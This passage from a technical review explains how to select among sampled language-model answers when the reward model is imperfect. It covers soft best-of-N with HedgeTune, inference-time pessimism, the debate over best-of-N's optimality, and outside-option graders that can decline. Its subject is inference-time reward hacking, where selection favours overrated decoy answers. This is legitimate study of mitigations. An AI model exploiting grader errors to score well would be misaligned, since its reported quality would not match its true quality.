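A developer with only one grader can reduce the influence of extreme scores by picking a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. Soft best-of-N does this by making each candidate's probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With λ = 5, it returns 12 from the list half the time and 18 about 40 percent of the time. This is better than always returning 18, but the best λ depends on where the grader makes mistakes.

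Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a way to set it, called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of answers with both the grader's score and a measure of true quality. A program converts the scores to quantiles and looks for the setting at which a small change no longer alters the average true quality of the selected answer. For best-of-N, with true quality r(u) at quantile u, the condition is

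∫ r(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

Soft best-of-N applied to quantiles meets the condition when quality and quantile are uncorrelated among the answers the rule selects. Favouring high scores more strongly would then not improve quality further.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average true quality has at most one peak or trough as selection becomes more aggressive. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose 3 percent of answers in the bottom 90 percent of scores are correct, as are 25 percent of those in the next 9 percent, 5 percent of those in the next 0.9 percent and 50 percent of those in the top 0.1 percent. Best-of-N then succeeds 20 percent of the time with 25 samples, 16 percent with 150 and 33 percent with 1,000. A search that stops at the first peak would miss the higher success rate at 1,000 samples.

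In one of their simulations, the grader was wrong only about the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. With roughly 50 or more samples, tuned soft selection got about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-N. They also trained small graders on the preferences of a larger reward model, which stood in for true quality, and tuning again avoided the decline. These results show that the tuning works when the developer can measure quality, but not how to tune for correctness when labels are scarce.

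Inference-time pessimism instead limits how much more likely selection can make any one answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, multiply each answer's original probability by

max(0, score − t)/β,

where β controls the amount of caution and the cut-off t makes the new probabilities sum to one. In practice, a program estimates t from N sampled answers. It then draws new answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability that rises in a straight line from 0 at the cut-off to 1 at the highest possible score. It returns the first answer it accepts.

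If we treat the eight candidates on the list as all the answers the model could give, β = 0.1 puts the cut-off at about 0.62. The rule then returns 18 with probability 42 percent and 12 with probability 58 percent, and never returns the other answers.

The limit matters most for rare decoys. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the rule can make an answer at most 11 times as likely. If one answer in 10,000 is a decoy with the highest score, the rule returns it at most 0.11 percent of the time, however many samples it draws. Best-of-10,000 returns it 63 percent of the time.

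Pessimism gives little protection against a common decoy, which can win without a large boost. The limit also makes correct answers less likely to be selected when they are rare. Suppose a perfect grader gives every correct answer in the running example a score of 1 and every wrong one 0. The rule then always returns a correct answer when β is 0.05 or less, but does so only 29 percent of the time when β is 0.2.

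In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), the right amount of caution depends on the upper tail of the scores. The paper measures how far each score falls below the maximum, and calls the tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum and light when such answers are extremely rare. This tail describes the scores, whereas the heavy tails in *Whether or Where?* describe the grader's errors. A developer can measure the scores without labels, but can't tell from them whether the answers near the maximum are correct.

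### The dispute over best-of-N

Huang and colleagues argue that best-of-N is suboptimal even with the best choice of N. They measure a grader by its root-mean-square error ε on the model's ordinary answers, and a selection rule by its regret, which is how far its average quality falls below that of a good alternative model. Regret also depends on coverage C, which is larger when the original model rarely writes the answers that the good model prefers. In the running example, a good model that keeps only the correct answers makes each one 20 times as likely, so C is 20.

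Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the regret of best-of-N by

C/N + √N × ε.

With more samples, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, but the second rises because they are also more likely to include one that the grader badly overrates. At the best N, the worst-case regret of best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3). With a well-chosen β, the worst-case regret of pessimism is proportional to ε, which is provably the best any rule can guarantee. If the grader's error falls to an eighth, the bound on regret falls to an eighth for pessimism but only to a quarter for best-of-N.

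In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), Sriraman and Block reach a conclusion more favourable to best-of-N by changing both measures. They judge a grader by how often it misorders two ordinary answers, and a selection rule by its win rate, the chance that its answer is better than a random one from the original model. Under these measures, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal and that pessimism can be arbitrarily worse.

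They justify the new measures by noting that reward models learn from comparisons and best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every score changes ε but not the candidate that best-of-N picks. With pessimistic selection, however, doubling the scores on the list while keeping β at 0.1 lowers the chance of returning 12 from 58 to 50 percent. Average true reward is also hard to interpret when people have only compared answers and never measured their quality.

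The theorems make different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. The two papers largely agree about answers that are simply right or wrong. Keeping only the correct answers makes each of them more likely by the same factor. In that case, Huang and colleagues' bound for tuned best-of-N matches the best possible rate apart from a logarithmic factor. The papers disagree mainly about answers of varying quality, such as essays.

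A rule can also have a high win rate while selecting many wrong answers. If a rule returns a correct answer with probability s and the base rate is p, its win rate, counting ties as half, is 1/2 + (s − p)/2. With best-of-100, the bell-curve grader in the running example has s = 0.33, so its win rate is 64 percent even though two-thirds of the selected answers are wrong.

According to both papers, too large an N can make best-of-N worse. In experiments by Huang and colleagues on GSM8K with the OASST reward model, best-of-N became less accurate as N grew, while pessimism did not. But Sriraman and Block point out that in those experiments, best-of-N with the best N mostly gave better answers than pessimism or needed fewer samples. They also propose a modified best-of-N that penalises moving too far from the model's usual answers, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as N grows.

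For math and code, a developer who can choose N using labelled prompts has little theoretical reason to switch to pessimism. Pessimism is more useful when N is large for other reasons or when the best N varies between prompts, though β still needs tuning.

### Declining to answer

All the rules so far return an answer even if all the candidates are wrong. An accept-or-reject threshold can prevent this, but ordinary preference data only compare answers, so they don't show what score an acceptable answer should get. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, solve this by letting annotators reject every answer they are shown, a choice economists call an outside option.

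The reward model gives the outside option a score of 0. If the answers to a prompt have scores R_1 to R_J, the probability that an annotator chooses answer i is

e^(R_i) / (1 + e^(R_1) + … + e^(R_J)),

and the probability of rejecting them all is 1 divided by the same sum. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices. Adding a constant to every answer's score now changes the loss, because the 1 stays the same, so the data fix the zero point for each prompt. A positive score means that an annotator would more likely accept the answer than reject it.

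Suppose two answers score −1 and −2. A Bradley-Terry model gives only the probability that the first is better, which is 73 percent. The new model also gives a 67 percent probability that an annotator would reject both.

The training data has to keep its original share of rejections. If annotators reject 10 percent of answers shown one at a time and a developer rebalances the data to 50 percent, every score falls by log 9, or about 2.2. An answer that should score 2 then gets −0.2, and the system rejects it. The public dataset HelpSteer2-Preference includes a label for cases where neither response is valid, but its developers removed those examples before training.

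Rho and Lee use the scores to sample in small batches. With a budget of 32 answers, for example, a system could write eight, check whether the best is acceptable, and write eight more only if it is not. If no batch contains an acceptable answer, a system with a strict threshold declines to answer or passes the request to a person. A more lenient threshold saves time by letting the system stop early.

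In their test, ordinary best-of-N returned more than twice as many unacceptable answers at N = 32 as at N = 1. The strict version returned 70 percent fewer unacceptable answers than best-of-N, and the fast version cut the average running time by more than 22 percent. These gains come from different settings, so a developer can't expect both at once. The test covers only the sentiment of film reviews, which is probably easier to judge than the correctness of a proof.

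With the outside option, the grader learns what annotators accept, which isn't always correct. If we read the scores on the list as probabilities of acceptance, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a reward of 0. The system would decline if only candidates 4 to 8, all of them wrong, were available. With the full list it still returns the decoy, 18, because that has the highest score, well above the threshold.
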